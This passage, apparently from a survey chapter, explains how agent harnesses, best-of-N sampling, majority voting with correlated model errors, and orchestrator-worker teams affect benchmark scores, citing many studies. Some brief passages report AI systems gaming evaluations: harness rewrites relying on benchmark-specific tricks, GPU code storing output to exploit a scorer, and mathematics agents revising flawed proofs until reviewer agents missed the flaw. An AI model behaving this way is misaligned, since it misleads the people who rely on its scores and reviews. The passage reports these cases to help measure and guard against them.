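Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, developed a way to separate useful improvements from such shortcuts. They studied harnesses that a model repeatedly rewrites to raise a benchmark score. They gave the original harness as much computation as the rewritten one, for instance by letting it answer several times, and measured how much its score rose. They also disabled any benchmark-specific tricks in the rewritten harness and measured how much its score fell. Any remaining gain might be a general improvement.

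In the 21 cases with a clear gain, tricks accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. For one very small model, the harness for a simulated household grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and completed every task it had been developed on, using a built-in list of where objects usually are and never calling the model. Software repair showed little sign of tricks. But two software repair harnesses whose entire gain remained unexplained did worse than the originals on new tasks, so unexplained gains don't necessarily reflect general improvement.

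Some automatic changes carry over to new tasks from the same benchmark. In *Self-Harness* (2026), scores on such tasks rose in all nine model-benchmark combinations, with the tools and budget unchanged. This is encouraging, though tasks from one benchmark can share exploitable patterns.

### Why a model may fail to learn what its harness does

If a harness helps, a developer might record its successful runs and train the model to work that way unaided. Gai, Block and Risteski tried this on competition mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The model solved about 31% of the test problems by itself. Their largest harness raised the score to 43.6% by calling the model 85 times per problem, with 64 calls to produce separate solutions and 21 to combine solutions in groups of four. Copies of the model trained on written records of such runs levelled off at about 36%.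 A model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap.

The same thing happened with small models on bracket sequences and box-pushing puzzles. More training data, longer training and different ways of writing the records made little difference to models of the original size. Larger models caught up, and models of the original size could learn a simpler harness on familiar kinds of problems.

Gai and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why imitation can fail. Suppose a map has $N$ places joined by one-way streets, and the task is to determine whether it is possible to drive from $s$ to $t$. The model only has to answer whether a street leads directly from one given place to another, which it can look up. The harness starts a list with $s$, uses the model's answers to add every place that a street from $s$ leads to directly, and repeats this for each new place. After at most $N^2$ questions,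 the list contains every place that can be reached from $s$, including $t$ if the drive is possible.

Without the harness, a model has to answer the question by passing the map through a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions about precision and size, such a model can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. The street problem is among the hardest in another class, NL. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems in NL lie outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no amount of training will let such a model solve the street problem for every map.

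A little written reasoning doesn't help. If the model can choose from $k$ symbols and writes $c\log_2 n$ of them for an input of length $n$, the number of possible texts is

$$k^{c\log_2 n} = n^{c\log_2 k}.$$

This grows slowly enough that a circuit could check every possible text in parallel with only two extra layers, so the problem would still have to be in TC⁰.

But the theorem allows very little reasoning. With $c=1$, it would permit about 20 symbols of reasoning for an input of a million symbols, while current models can write thousands. Gai and colleagues' arithmetic experiment tested longer reasoning. On expressions with 20 operations, a model that had learned to write only a few steps did far worse alone than in the harness. At 19 steps, it matched the harness, but it was then writing out nearly the entire calculation, so longer reasoning had replaced the harness. The harness also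 used a checker that had each correct step.

### Whether better models make harnesses unnecessary

There is good evidence that some harness gains are temporary. In Hu and colleagues' comparison on SWE-bench Verified, the harness OpenHands beat a minimal one by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 5.5 points with its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, step-by-step reasoning similarly began as a technique that outside researchers wrapped around GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into its model o1. The report predicts that the best general ideas from harness research will also be built into models.

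But better models sometimes gain more from a harness. On ProgramBench, Hu and colleagues found that only the newest models consistently did better with the elaborate harness OpenCode than with a minimal one. Qwen3.7-Max gained 8.8 points on ProgramBench but only 2.7 on SWE-bench Pro, where the task is to repair reported faults. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports a similar threshold. Rewriting the harness had no clear effect on three models whose plans were very poor, but it helped most of the models that started with better plans. A harness helps only if the model is good enough to use it and the task is hard enough that the model needs it. Developers may also have trained newer models specifically on software repair, which would make the harness look less useful for that task.

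How long a gain lasts seems to depend on what the harness supplies. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* predicts that detailed instructions that make up for a model's weaknesses will become unnecessary, but that context management will last, since a task longer than the context window needs some harness. Astra's results fit this prediction. It was much stronger than Sol in the Standard harness and still gained 36 points when the harness managed its memory better. Users may still stop noticing this part of the harness, because compaction is already a setting in OpenAI's service and a developer who buys access to the model can get the memory software with it.

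For someone choosing a product, the relevant score is the one with the harness they will use, and a gain from that harness is worth having even if it will disappear with the next model. Comparing two models works better with the same harness for both, as long as it doesn't discard something one of them relies on. In a forecast, adding the expected gain from harnesses to the expected gain from models counts part of the gain twice if the next model will learn some of what today's harness does. A low score in a minimal harness is also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. For example, two existing settings nearly tripled Sol's score.

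## Running many independent attempts and keeping the best

The simplest way to use many agents is to give them all the same task, have them work independently and keep the best result. A hundred attempts cost a hundred times as much as one, but they take little longer if they run at the same time. The agents don't have to divide the work or read each other's messages, so a collaborating team has to outperform this method to justify the extra communication.

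The method is called best-of-N sampling, and researchers have used it with language models since at least 2021. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues measured how the proportion of problems solved at least once grows with the number of attempts.

### Success in at least one attempt

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$, the formula for pass@k given earlier. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty.

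The formula applies to one task at a time. On a whole benchmark, a 5% success rate could mean that the agent succeeds 10% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the others. Fifty attempts would then solve about 50% of the tasks, not 92%, and further attempts would add almost nothing, because repetition only helps on tasks that the agent has some chance of solving.

### The best of several scores

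Many tasks are scored rather than marked pass or fail. To estimate the best score that $N$ attempts would produce, Wang and colleagues take a pool of finished runs, form every possible group of $N$ runs, and average the groups' best scores. Suppose five runs score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. The expected score of one run is the mean, 5.4. Among the ten possible pairs, the better score is 9 in four, 7 in three, 5 in two and 4 in one, which averages 7.1. The expected best score is 8.0 for three runs, 8.6 for four and 9 for all five, so each extra run adds less than the one before.

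If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best of $N$ attempts is roughly

$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

The square root comes from the shape of the bell curve. The best of $N$ runs usually scores near the level that only one run in $N$ exceeds. The chance of scoring more than $u$ standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as $e^{-u^2/2}$, and setting this equal to $1/N$ gives $u=\sqrt{2\ln N}$.

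The approximation is too high for realistic numbers of agents. For 100 attempts, it puts the best score 3.03 standard deviations above the mean, while the exact value is 2.51. Wang and colleagues had about 100 agents work separately on a machine-learning task in which the model must classify the points of a network. The agents averaged 52.1 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 11.8. The approximation predicts a best score of 87.9, and the exact value predicts 81.7. The actual best score was 81.5.

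The benefit of additional attempts shrinks quickly. Going from one attempt to ten adds 1.54 standard deviations, and the next ninety add only 0.97.

### How soon independent attempts stop helping

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues reported this measurement for 12 long tasks, including formal proofs, GPU programming and structural design. The agents ran Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, usually for 12 hours each, and could have most of their attempts scored as they worked. Fifty independent agents achieved 81% to 100% of the improvement over a single agent that 100 agents did, and 20 agents achieved 60% to 94%. The table gives the results for five of the tasks.

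| Task | One agent | Best of 10 | Best of 50 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying points in a network (0–100) | 52.1 | 69.1 | 76.8 | 81.5 |
| Gravity measurements in geophysics (0–100) | 9.5 | 21.0 | 28.7 | 33.1 |
| Filling gaps in a formal proof (0–100) | 3.5 | 12.2 | 17.7 | 19.0 |
| Balancing load between processors (0–1) | 0.566 | 0.720 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| GPU code for one layer of a model (runs per millisecond) | 7.27 | 11.21 | 11.77 | 11.83 |

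This flattening is about what the bell curve predicts, since the best of 50 normally distributed scores has 90% of the gain of the best of 100. But each pool had only about 100 runs, so the data can't show how good the best of a much larger number of attempts would be. The last column is already close to the best run in the pool, since half of all possible groups of 50 contain that run. A success that happens once in a thousand attempts would probably not appear at all.

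The bell curve predicts the best score poorly when some runs fail badly. On a task about placing advertisements, the agents averaged 62.0 with a standard deviation of 17.9. The exact calculation then predicts a best score of 107, but the scale stops at 100 and the actual best was 77.3. The prediction was too high because the failed runs had increased the standard deviation without making the good runs any better.

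More attempts are also no substitute for a better model if the weaker model rarely makes much progress. On the formal proof, one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol did better than the best of 100 Qwen runs, and the best of five GPT-5.6-sol runs scored 47.9. The study estimates that those five runs cost about as much as 80 Qwen runs. But GPT-5.6-sol's scores varied little from run to run, so repeating it added little.

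A gain that looks like the result of teamwork can also come from making more independent attempts. On the network task, pairs of agents that shared notes for six hours beat single agents that worked for twelve. The pairs averaged 57.4, but the better of two six-hour runs without sharing averaged 57.6, so the second attempt alone could explain the gain. Sharing did better only when about five or more pairs worked on the task and only the best pair's score counted. Larger teams in the same study beat independent agents on most tasks, as a later section describes.

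Keeping the highest score also favours any run that exploits a fault in the scorer. Without checks, more attempts make it more likely that the winning entry does this. In an earlier version of the GPU task, code could look very fast by storing its output and returning it again. Wang and colleagues closed this loophole and excluded runs that had used known exploits on two tasks.

### Choosing an answer without a verifier

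Without a verifier, a correct attempt is useful only if something else can pick it out. The usual substitute is majority voting, in which the most common answer wins. (It works for short answers, but two correct programs or proofs are rarely identical.)

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models without tools on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%. A perfect verifier would therefore have scored about 8 points higher than the best model, while majority voting scored about 6 points lower.

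The 98.4% is no better than chance. Each question had four options, so 15 random guesses would include at least one right answer on 98.7% of the questions. The figure therefore doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the models collectively know the answer. A verifier would itself have to know Colombian law to pick out the right option.

Voting can work well if voters make mistakes independently. If eleven voters each have a 65% chance of being right on every yes-or-no question, the majority is right 85% of the time. Repeated runs of one model don't behave like this, because some questions are harder for it than others. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest. Its average is still 65%. With eleven runs, the majority is almost always right on the first group and almost always wrong on the second, so it is right 74%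 of the time overall. Adding more runs can't raise this above 75%. Yet at least one of the eleven runs is right on 98% of the questions, so a verifier would help far more than extra votes.

The runs in this example are independent on any given question, which is all that pass@k requires. Across all the questions, however, their errors are correlated, meaning that a run is more likely to be wrong on a question that another run got wrong.

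### How many votes a group is worth

Statisticians express this loss as an effective number of votes. Let $v$ be the variance of one vote, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two votes. The average of $n$ votes then has variance

$$\frac{v}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr).$$

An average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent votes would have variance $v/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

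$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

The correlation in the example above is about 0.3, so ten votes are worth 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent votes. A hundred are worth just under 3.3. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that this value can never exceed $1/\rho$, which here is about 3.3. The formula compares how much averages vary, so it doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote.

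Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of nine models from seven families was equivalent to. The models read pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The first five models already provided almost two of these, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the total above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

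The vote scored 72.0% and the best single model 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the vote was 6.5 and 2.5 points behind the best model. Established methods, such as weighting the votes by accuracy, recovered at most 11% of the loss from correlation, even with access to the correct answers.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable answers, because Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators and deliberately included many items that divided the annotators. But the low number of effective votes isn't due to having too few models. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 models on questions from the same collection and still found only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes.

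### The Ringelmann effect

The formula for effective votes treats $\rho$ as fixed, but the correlation could fall as a group grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, allow for this by writing the correlation in a group of $N$ agents as $cN^{-\beta}$. The effective size of the group is then

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+c(N-1)N^{-\beta}}.$$

If $\beta$ is 0, the effective size has a ceiling of $1/c$. If $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but more slowly than the group. The name comes from Maximilien Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that people pulling on a rope together each contribute less as the group gets larger.

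Bertalanič and Fortuna mainly tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in groups of up to 30. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, separate attempts had ceilings of only 1.1 and 1.2. On arithmetic word problems with large numbers, where an answer can be any number, the fitted curve gives about 4.7 for 30 separate attempts. Results from groups of two, three and five agents predicted those for larger groups with an average error of 5.5%, so a developer could run a small trial to see whether more agents would add anything.

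These numbers measure how varied the answers are. Thirty agents that split evenly between two answers count as two, and thirty that all give the same answer count as one, even if that answer is right, so a low effective size is not always a failure. But when Bertalanič and Fortuna looked only at whether answers were right, they found a ceiling on every set of questions, including the arithmetic problems.

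They also let the agents read each other's answers and revise their own. The effective size of a group of 30 agents on the arithmetic problems was then about 1.8. Accuracy rose by 16.4 points from about 10%, but it rose by 18.2 points when each agent reread only its own earlier answer. The discussion therefore seems to have helped because the agents reconsidered their answers, and seeing other agents' answers added no measurable benefit.

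### How often different models make the same mistake

Different models often choose the same wrong answer, which limits how much using models from different companies can reduce correlation. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In the Colombian law test, models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

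Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even across different companies and designs. This limits the benefit of combining the best available models, though faulty questions may explain part of the agreement. One question in the Colombian law test had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)", and only one of the 15 models gave the answer marked as correct.

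These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while $\rho$ measures whether they tend to be wrong on the same questions. A vote can still produce the right answer when only one of these problems is present. For example, if most voters are wrong but give many different wrong answers, a minority that agrees on the right one can still win.

### How far mixing models helps

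*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, measured how strongly errors were correlated among 21 combinations of a model and a prompt. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. By the formula for effective votes, a group could reach at most 1.9 effective votes if all its voters came from one family and 2.9 if each came from a different one, so mixing families raises the limit by about one vote. The 21 combinations together amounted to about 2.6 effective votes but, unlike Kohli's panel, still did better as a group than any single member.

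Bertalanič and Fortuna report a similar effect. Compared with using Qwen alone, combining Qwen, Llama and Ministral models in discussion groups raised the ceiling from 1.2 to 1.9 on one set of multiple-choice questions, from 1.8 to 2.9 on the arithmetic problems, and from 1.2 to 1.8 on graduate-level science questions. But on the science questions, Llama alone and Ministral alone also had ceilings of about 1.8, so replacing Qwen with either one would have helped as much as mixing the three.

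The most favourable figures come from *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR. Across seven benchmarks, 16 identical agents voting on answers averaged 65.3%. Two agents with different models and different personas (roles described in the prompt, such as "expert mathematician") scored 67.7%, and larger groups of this kind reached 76.9%. Groups with different models but no personas reached 71.5%, while groups with different personas but the same model reached 66.0%, so giving copies of one model different roles did little by itself.

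The baseline may overstate the gain because the 65.3% is an average over three models. The two-agent result doesn't show that a mixed pair beats 16 copies of the best of the three. All the models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues found that more varied text usually went with higher accuracy, but variety among wrong answers didn't reliably help.

Mixing models seems to help most when wrong answers are scattered. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), Qwen3-235B answered each problem 12 times, and two methods were used to choose among those answers. One took the majority answer. The other had four different models solve the problem once each and used their most common answer to choose among the 12. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for each method.

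| Questions | Majority of one model's answers | Choice by four models | At least one of the 12 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 65.4 | 72.6 | 79.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 43.8 | 46.2 | 48.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 33.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 |

On AIME, the four models found every available correct answer, though the 20-point gain amounts to six of 30 problems. All four gave the same wrong answer on 3% of the GPQA questions and 14% of the MMLU-Pro questions, where no vote among them could have helped, but this never happened on AIME. The GPQA scores are not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so they are weak evidence about how capable models would do in science. The other three models may simply have been better at mathematics than Qwen3-235B, but Liu reports that the advantage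 remained when the compared groups had equally accurate members, which supports the explanation that the different models' errors were less correlated.

A mixed group can still be less accurate than its best member if the others are much weaker. In the Colombian law test, the votes of models that scored below 60% counted as much as Gemini's. But choosing only the most accurate models isn't ideal either, because they often make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues started with groups of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two members with models ranked 15th or lower. Their measure of diversity rose by 25% to 56%, but the accuracy of the vote rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Finding the replacements also required questions with known answers.

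## Splitting a task between a coordinating agent and workers

In an orchestrator-worker team, each worker does only part of the task, whereas agents that attempt it independently each have to do all of it. But a worker has only the information the orchestrator gives it, and the orchestrator has only what the workers report, so the team can lose information in both directions.

### One question from plan to answer

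Anthropic asked its research system to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A single agent, searching slowly one step at a time, didn't find the answer, but a team of agents did.

The lead agent first makes a plan and saves it separately, because its harness cuts off the history at 200,000 tokens. A plan lets the workers search for different companies at the same time, but if it leaves out a company, no worker will look for it. The plan also determines much of the cost. Early versions sometimes started 50 workers for a simple question, so Anthropic put guidelines in the prompt. A simple fact needs one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison may need two to four workers with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may need more than ten workers.

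Next, the lead agent writes the workers' instructions. For the board question, it might name a group of companies, ask for current directors only, recommend company filings as the source and specify the format of the list. A worker can then do its part without knowing anything about the other companies. When instructions are vague, workers interpret them differently or duplicate each other's work. In one case, three workers were told little more than to research the semiconductor shortage. One studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while the other two both investigated the supply chains of 2025.

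The harness then starts the workers. In the general scheme of *SwarmBench* (2026), the orchestrator gives each new worker a role, a model, a set of tools and a starting context. Because that context is short, the worker can use most of its window for its own part of the task. In *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how cluttered a single agent's history becomes on command-line tasks. As the history grew from about 5 steps to about 30, the proportion of it that the agent needed for its current step fell from 33% to 14%, as judged by a second model.

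A worker that starts with a fresh context also lacks useful background. Shen and colleagues tested six kinds of team and found that new workers' tool calls failed up to 2.3 times as often in their first two steps as later. Steps that made no progress towards the overall goal were two to five times as common as with a single agent, and nearly all of them repeated something already tried.

Each worker condenses its findings into a report, which keeps the lead agent's history short. But if a worker lists a company's directors without giving sources, the lead agent can't tell whether a name came from this year's filing or an old news article, so it can't judge how far to trust it. Shortening a message also doesn't necessarily make it more relevant. In the teams that Shen and colleagues studied, 4% to 30% of messages were irrelevant to the agent that received them, and the rate was highest in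 the systems that compressed messages most.

Finally, the lead agent combines the reports, starts more workers if something is missing, and passes the result to a separate agent that adds citations. In Anthropic's 2025 system, the lead agent had to wait for a whole group of workers to finish, so it couldn't redirect a worker that had misunderstood its task, and one slow search could delay everyone. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) describes a team in which a worker that finishes early keeps its history and becomes a reviewer. The team's orchestrator can't send its final report until the harness unlocks the submission tool.

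### More agents or more tokens

Anthropic's 90.2% improvement is relative to a single Claude Opus 4 agent. Opus 4 also led the team, and the workers used Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, so better models can't explain the gain, but more computation might. Anthropic says its agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. A team therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, although these figures describe typical use, not the internal test.

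Anthropic also analysed what determined performance on BrowseComp, the test of finding obscure facts on the web. The number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in scores. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%, leaving 5% for everything else, including how well the agents divided the work.

This weakens the case that teamwork itself caused the 90.2% gain. If performance depends mainly on tokens, a single agent using as many tokens as the team might have done nearly as well, and Anthropic doesn't describe its comparison as compute-matched. But the 80% figure is a correlation from a different test, so it doesn't show that a single agent could have matched the team. An agent whose context window is full may be unable to make good use of more tokens, in which case dividing the work makes the extra tokens useful. Anthropic gives a similar explanation,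 crediting the teams' success mainly to their using enough tokens on the problem.

### Separate contexts for long inputs

One way to test this explanation is to give a single agent another way to deal with a full window and see how much of the team's advantage remains. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this with its model Kimi K2.5. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives BrowseComp scores of 60.6% for a single agent, 78.4% for a team with K2.5 as orchestrator, and 74.9% for a single agent that could discard its history when the window filled up. Clearing the context therefore raised the single agent's score by 14.3 points, compared with 17.8 for using a team, which left the team only 3.5 points ahead.

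The team reached its score in fewer consecutive steps, but steps that workers take at the same time hardly count in that comparison. The remaining 3.5 points could still be due to more computation.

Separate contexts should help most when the material can't fit into one window. Suppose a question depends on 120 documents of 10,000 tokens each, or 1.2 million tokens. K2.5's window in these tests held about 256,000. Ten workers could read 12 documents each, or 120,000 tokens. If each then wrote a 2,000-token report, the orchestrator would have only 20,000 tokens to read. A single agent could also read the documents in batches and take notes, but it would take much longer. However, the orchestrator would notice a contradiction between the third document and the ninety-seventh only if the reports mentioned both conflicting passages.

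Moonshot's in-house test includes jobs with more than 100 documents, bulk downloads, and texts of over 100,000 words. The team scored 58.3 and the single agent 41.6. Moonshot designed these jobs to reward parallel work, so the results better indicate what a team can add under favourable conditions than what it adds in general. On WideSearch, a public test of collecting many facts from the web, the team scored 79.0 and the single agent 72.7.

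Short histories also reduce rereading. If ten workers split the 100 steps of the example in the first section, they would read 550,000 tokens in total instead of about five million, not counting what the orchestrator reads. Anthropic's teams still use more tokens than single agents, which suggests that they do much more work in total and duplicate some of it.

### Training the orchestrator

Anthropic improved its lead agent mostly by rewriting the prompt. Moonshot instead used reinforcement learning to train K2.5 to decide when to start workers and what to ask of them. It trained only the orchestrator and ran the workers on fixed earlier versions of the model, because whether the final answer is right doesn't show how well each agent did.

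The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* gives the reward as

$$r=\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the final result. With this term alone, the orchestrator might do everything itself and never learn when workers help, so $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards it for starting them. Because it could then collect reward by starting many workers with pointless tasks, $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards completed subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduced the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, leaving only the reward for the final result.

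Moonshot also limited how long a run could take, measured in critical steps. If a run has $T$ stages, and in each stage the orchestrator either acts or starts a group of workers, the total is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}+\max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\Bigr),$$

where $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$ and $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ is the number that worker $i$ takes. Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to start three workers, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps. Together the agents take 53 steps, but only 31 are critical. Splitting the longest job into two jobs of 15 steps reduces the critical steps to 16. Ten additional workers with short jobs would leave the number unchanged, so this limit encourages the orchestrator to save time but not to save money.

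During training, accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together. The published scores compare the trained team with a single agent, so they don't show how much a team with an untrained orchestrator would have gained.

Kimi offers the K2.5 team as a research preview with up to 100 workers and 1,500 coordinated steps, according to its release page. Its successor, K2.6, allows up to 300 workers and 4,000 steps, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). K2.5 was the only industrial system in that review whose developer had explicitly disclosed training the orchestrator with reinforcement learning. The K2.6 figures come from product material and state only the product's limits, so they aren't evidence that 300 workers do better than 100.

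### Cursor's database

In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes how Cursor, a company that sells AI coding software, had orchestrator-worker teams of agents rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust. The agents had SQLite's 835-page manual but no internet access, source code, tests or working copy of the program. Planner agents divided the job into parts, and divided those again where necessary. Worker agents did no planning and wrote all the code.

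Cursor gave the same task to an older version of its system. The agents saved their changes to a shared codebase in units called commits, and when two agents changed the same part of a file, they created a merge conflict that someone had to resolve. With xAI's model Grok 4.5, the old system made 68,000 commits in about two hours and accumulated more than 70,000 conflicts before Cursor paused it. One file had 7,771 conflicts and edits from 1,173 agents. Planners that had no information about each other also built three separate packages for SQL, a database query language.

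The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. It also made commits at about a seventieth of the old rate, so conflicts per commit may have fallen much less than total conflicts. Lin considers most of the old system's activity wasted work.

Cursor made several changes to achieve this:

- Planners now make the design decisions themselves, and no two of them may assign the same decision to different groups of workers.
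- Agents record decisions in shared documents. Code that depends on a decision refers to its document, and the compiler checks the reference.
- When two changes conflict, a third agent that wrote neither of them resolves the conflict. Workers had tended to overwrite the other change or give up their own.
- Workers can report a file that has grown too large. The system then blocks new changes to it until another agent has split it up.
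- An agent may change central code outside its own task if it leaves a comment explaining why. Other agents find the comment when their code stops compiling.

Cursor also added reviewers with access to different information, such as a worker's whole history, only its output, or only the codebase. Lin suspects that these reviews helped a lot to maintain code quality, but does not report the separate effect of the reviews or of any other change.

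Cursor scored each database on millions of queries with known answers, without telling the agents about the test. After four hours, the new system passed between 73% and 85% of the test, depending on the models, and the old system between 11% and 77%. All four configurations of the new system later reached 100%. With Claude Fable 5 as planner, the old system also eventually reached 100%, but its database engine had 64,305 lines of code, compared with 9,908 for the new system's.

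The Decoder article *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* lists the total cost of each combination of models. Cursor graded the last two runs only informally.

| Planner | Worker | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 | $5,153 |
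| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5 | $20,057 |

Most of the tokens went to workers, so a cheap worker model saves a lot of money. Workers cost $411 in the cheapest run and $9,373 in the run with GPT-5.5 workers. According to The Decoder's figures, the GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens and the cheapest run used 2.6 billion. Averaged over all tokens, the GPT-5.5 run cost only about 1.4 times as much per token, so most of the difference in total cost came from the number of tokens. The Decoder, however, attributes the difference in worker cost almost entirely to price.

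The planner also affected how much the workers had to do. Fable 5 costs about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8 but used so few tokens that its planning was slightly cheaper. However, its workers used several times as many tokens as Opus's workers, which made the whole run more expensive.

This is Cursor's own account of a product it sells, and Composer, the worker model in the cheapest run, is also Cursor's. The company checked the new code for cheating and published the code from one run, so outsiders can do some checking. But the models may have learned parts of SQLite's public source code in training, even though the agents couldn't look it up. The experiment is good evidence that the new system coordinates agents better than the old one, but without a graded single-agent run, it can't show that a team was better than one agent. Lin suspects that teams benefit more from short, focused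 contexts than from working in parallel, which would fit the Kimi result, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Checking the parts before combining them

An orchestrator can combine workers' reports perfectly and still produce a bad result if one worker's part is wrong. *AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a system in which a reviewer must accept each part before work that depends on it can start. The agent that assigns a part specifies what the result must contain and what evidence should support it. The reviewer, usually the same agent, then accepts the result or returns it with corrections.

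LongCLI-Bench has 20 long programming tasks, and an agent passes a task only if its new code works and everything that worked before still does. Compared with single agents using the same models, AutoSwarm raised the pass rate by 10.0 points with MiniMax-M3, 12.5 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 15.0 with GPT-5.6-Luna, an average of 12.5. Each system attempted every task twice, so a gain of 12.5 points is five more successes in 40 attempts. The comparison didn't equalize compute, so a single agent might have closed part of the gap with repeated attempts or longer runs.

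In one of these tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to build the part of a database that keeps recently used data in memory. Working alone, it left a required component empty, the one that chooses which data to remove when memory is full. AutoSwarm assigned that component to a separate worker and tested it separately, so it could not be overlooked.

A second test suggests that the reviews mattered more than the division of work. On 117 Minecraft crafting problems, a single GPT-5.6-Luna agent solved 60.7%, AutoSwarm solved 74.4%, and a plain team of one coordinator and three workers solved only 48.7%. When Li and colleagues removed only the reviews from AutoSwarm, it solved 61.5%, one problem more than the single agent. These are single runs, but the 15-problem drop after removing the reviews is probably too large to be due to chance alone.

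Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician also relies on reviews and has two levels of coordinators. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a project coordinator that agrees on goals with a mathematician and assigns each goal to a second-level coordinator. The second-level coordinator uses workers to search the literature, write programs and attempt proofs. It then writes a report, which counts as finished only when all the reviewer agents approve it.

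The co-mathematician system solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%, on the original Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 19%. Epoch normally tests models in a harness that provides Python and limits tokens, but the co-mathematician had its own tools, no token limit and up to 48 hours per problem. The 29-point gain therefore combines the effects of teamwork, tools, reviews and extra computation. In a separate internal test, for example, the system solved a tiling problem by converting it into a logic puzzle and running an existing solver, while the models without the system tried theory alone.

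The mathematician Marc Lackenby asked the system about an open problem in group theory, and it returned a proof that one of its own reviewers had marked as flawed. Lackenby found the strategy clever, read the reviewer's objection and realised how to fill the gap, which led to a complete proof. If the coordinator had condensed the result to a report that the attempt had failed, he would not have had the proof to repair.

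Reviews can also go wrong. Zheng and colleagues found that agents unable to fix a flawed argument sometimes kept revising it until the reviewers no longer noticed the flaw. In other cases, agents and reviewers never agreed, and the reasoning got worse with each round.

### Which tasks divide well

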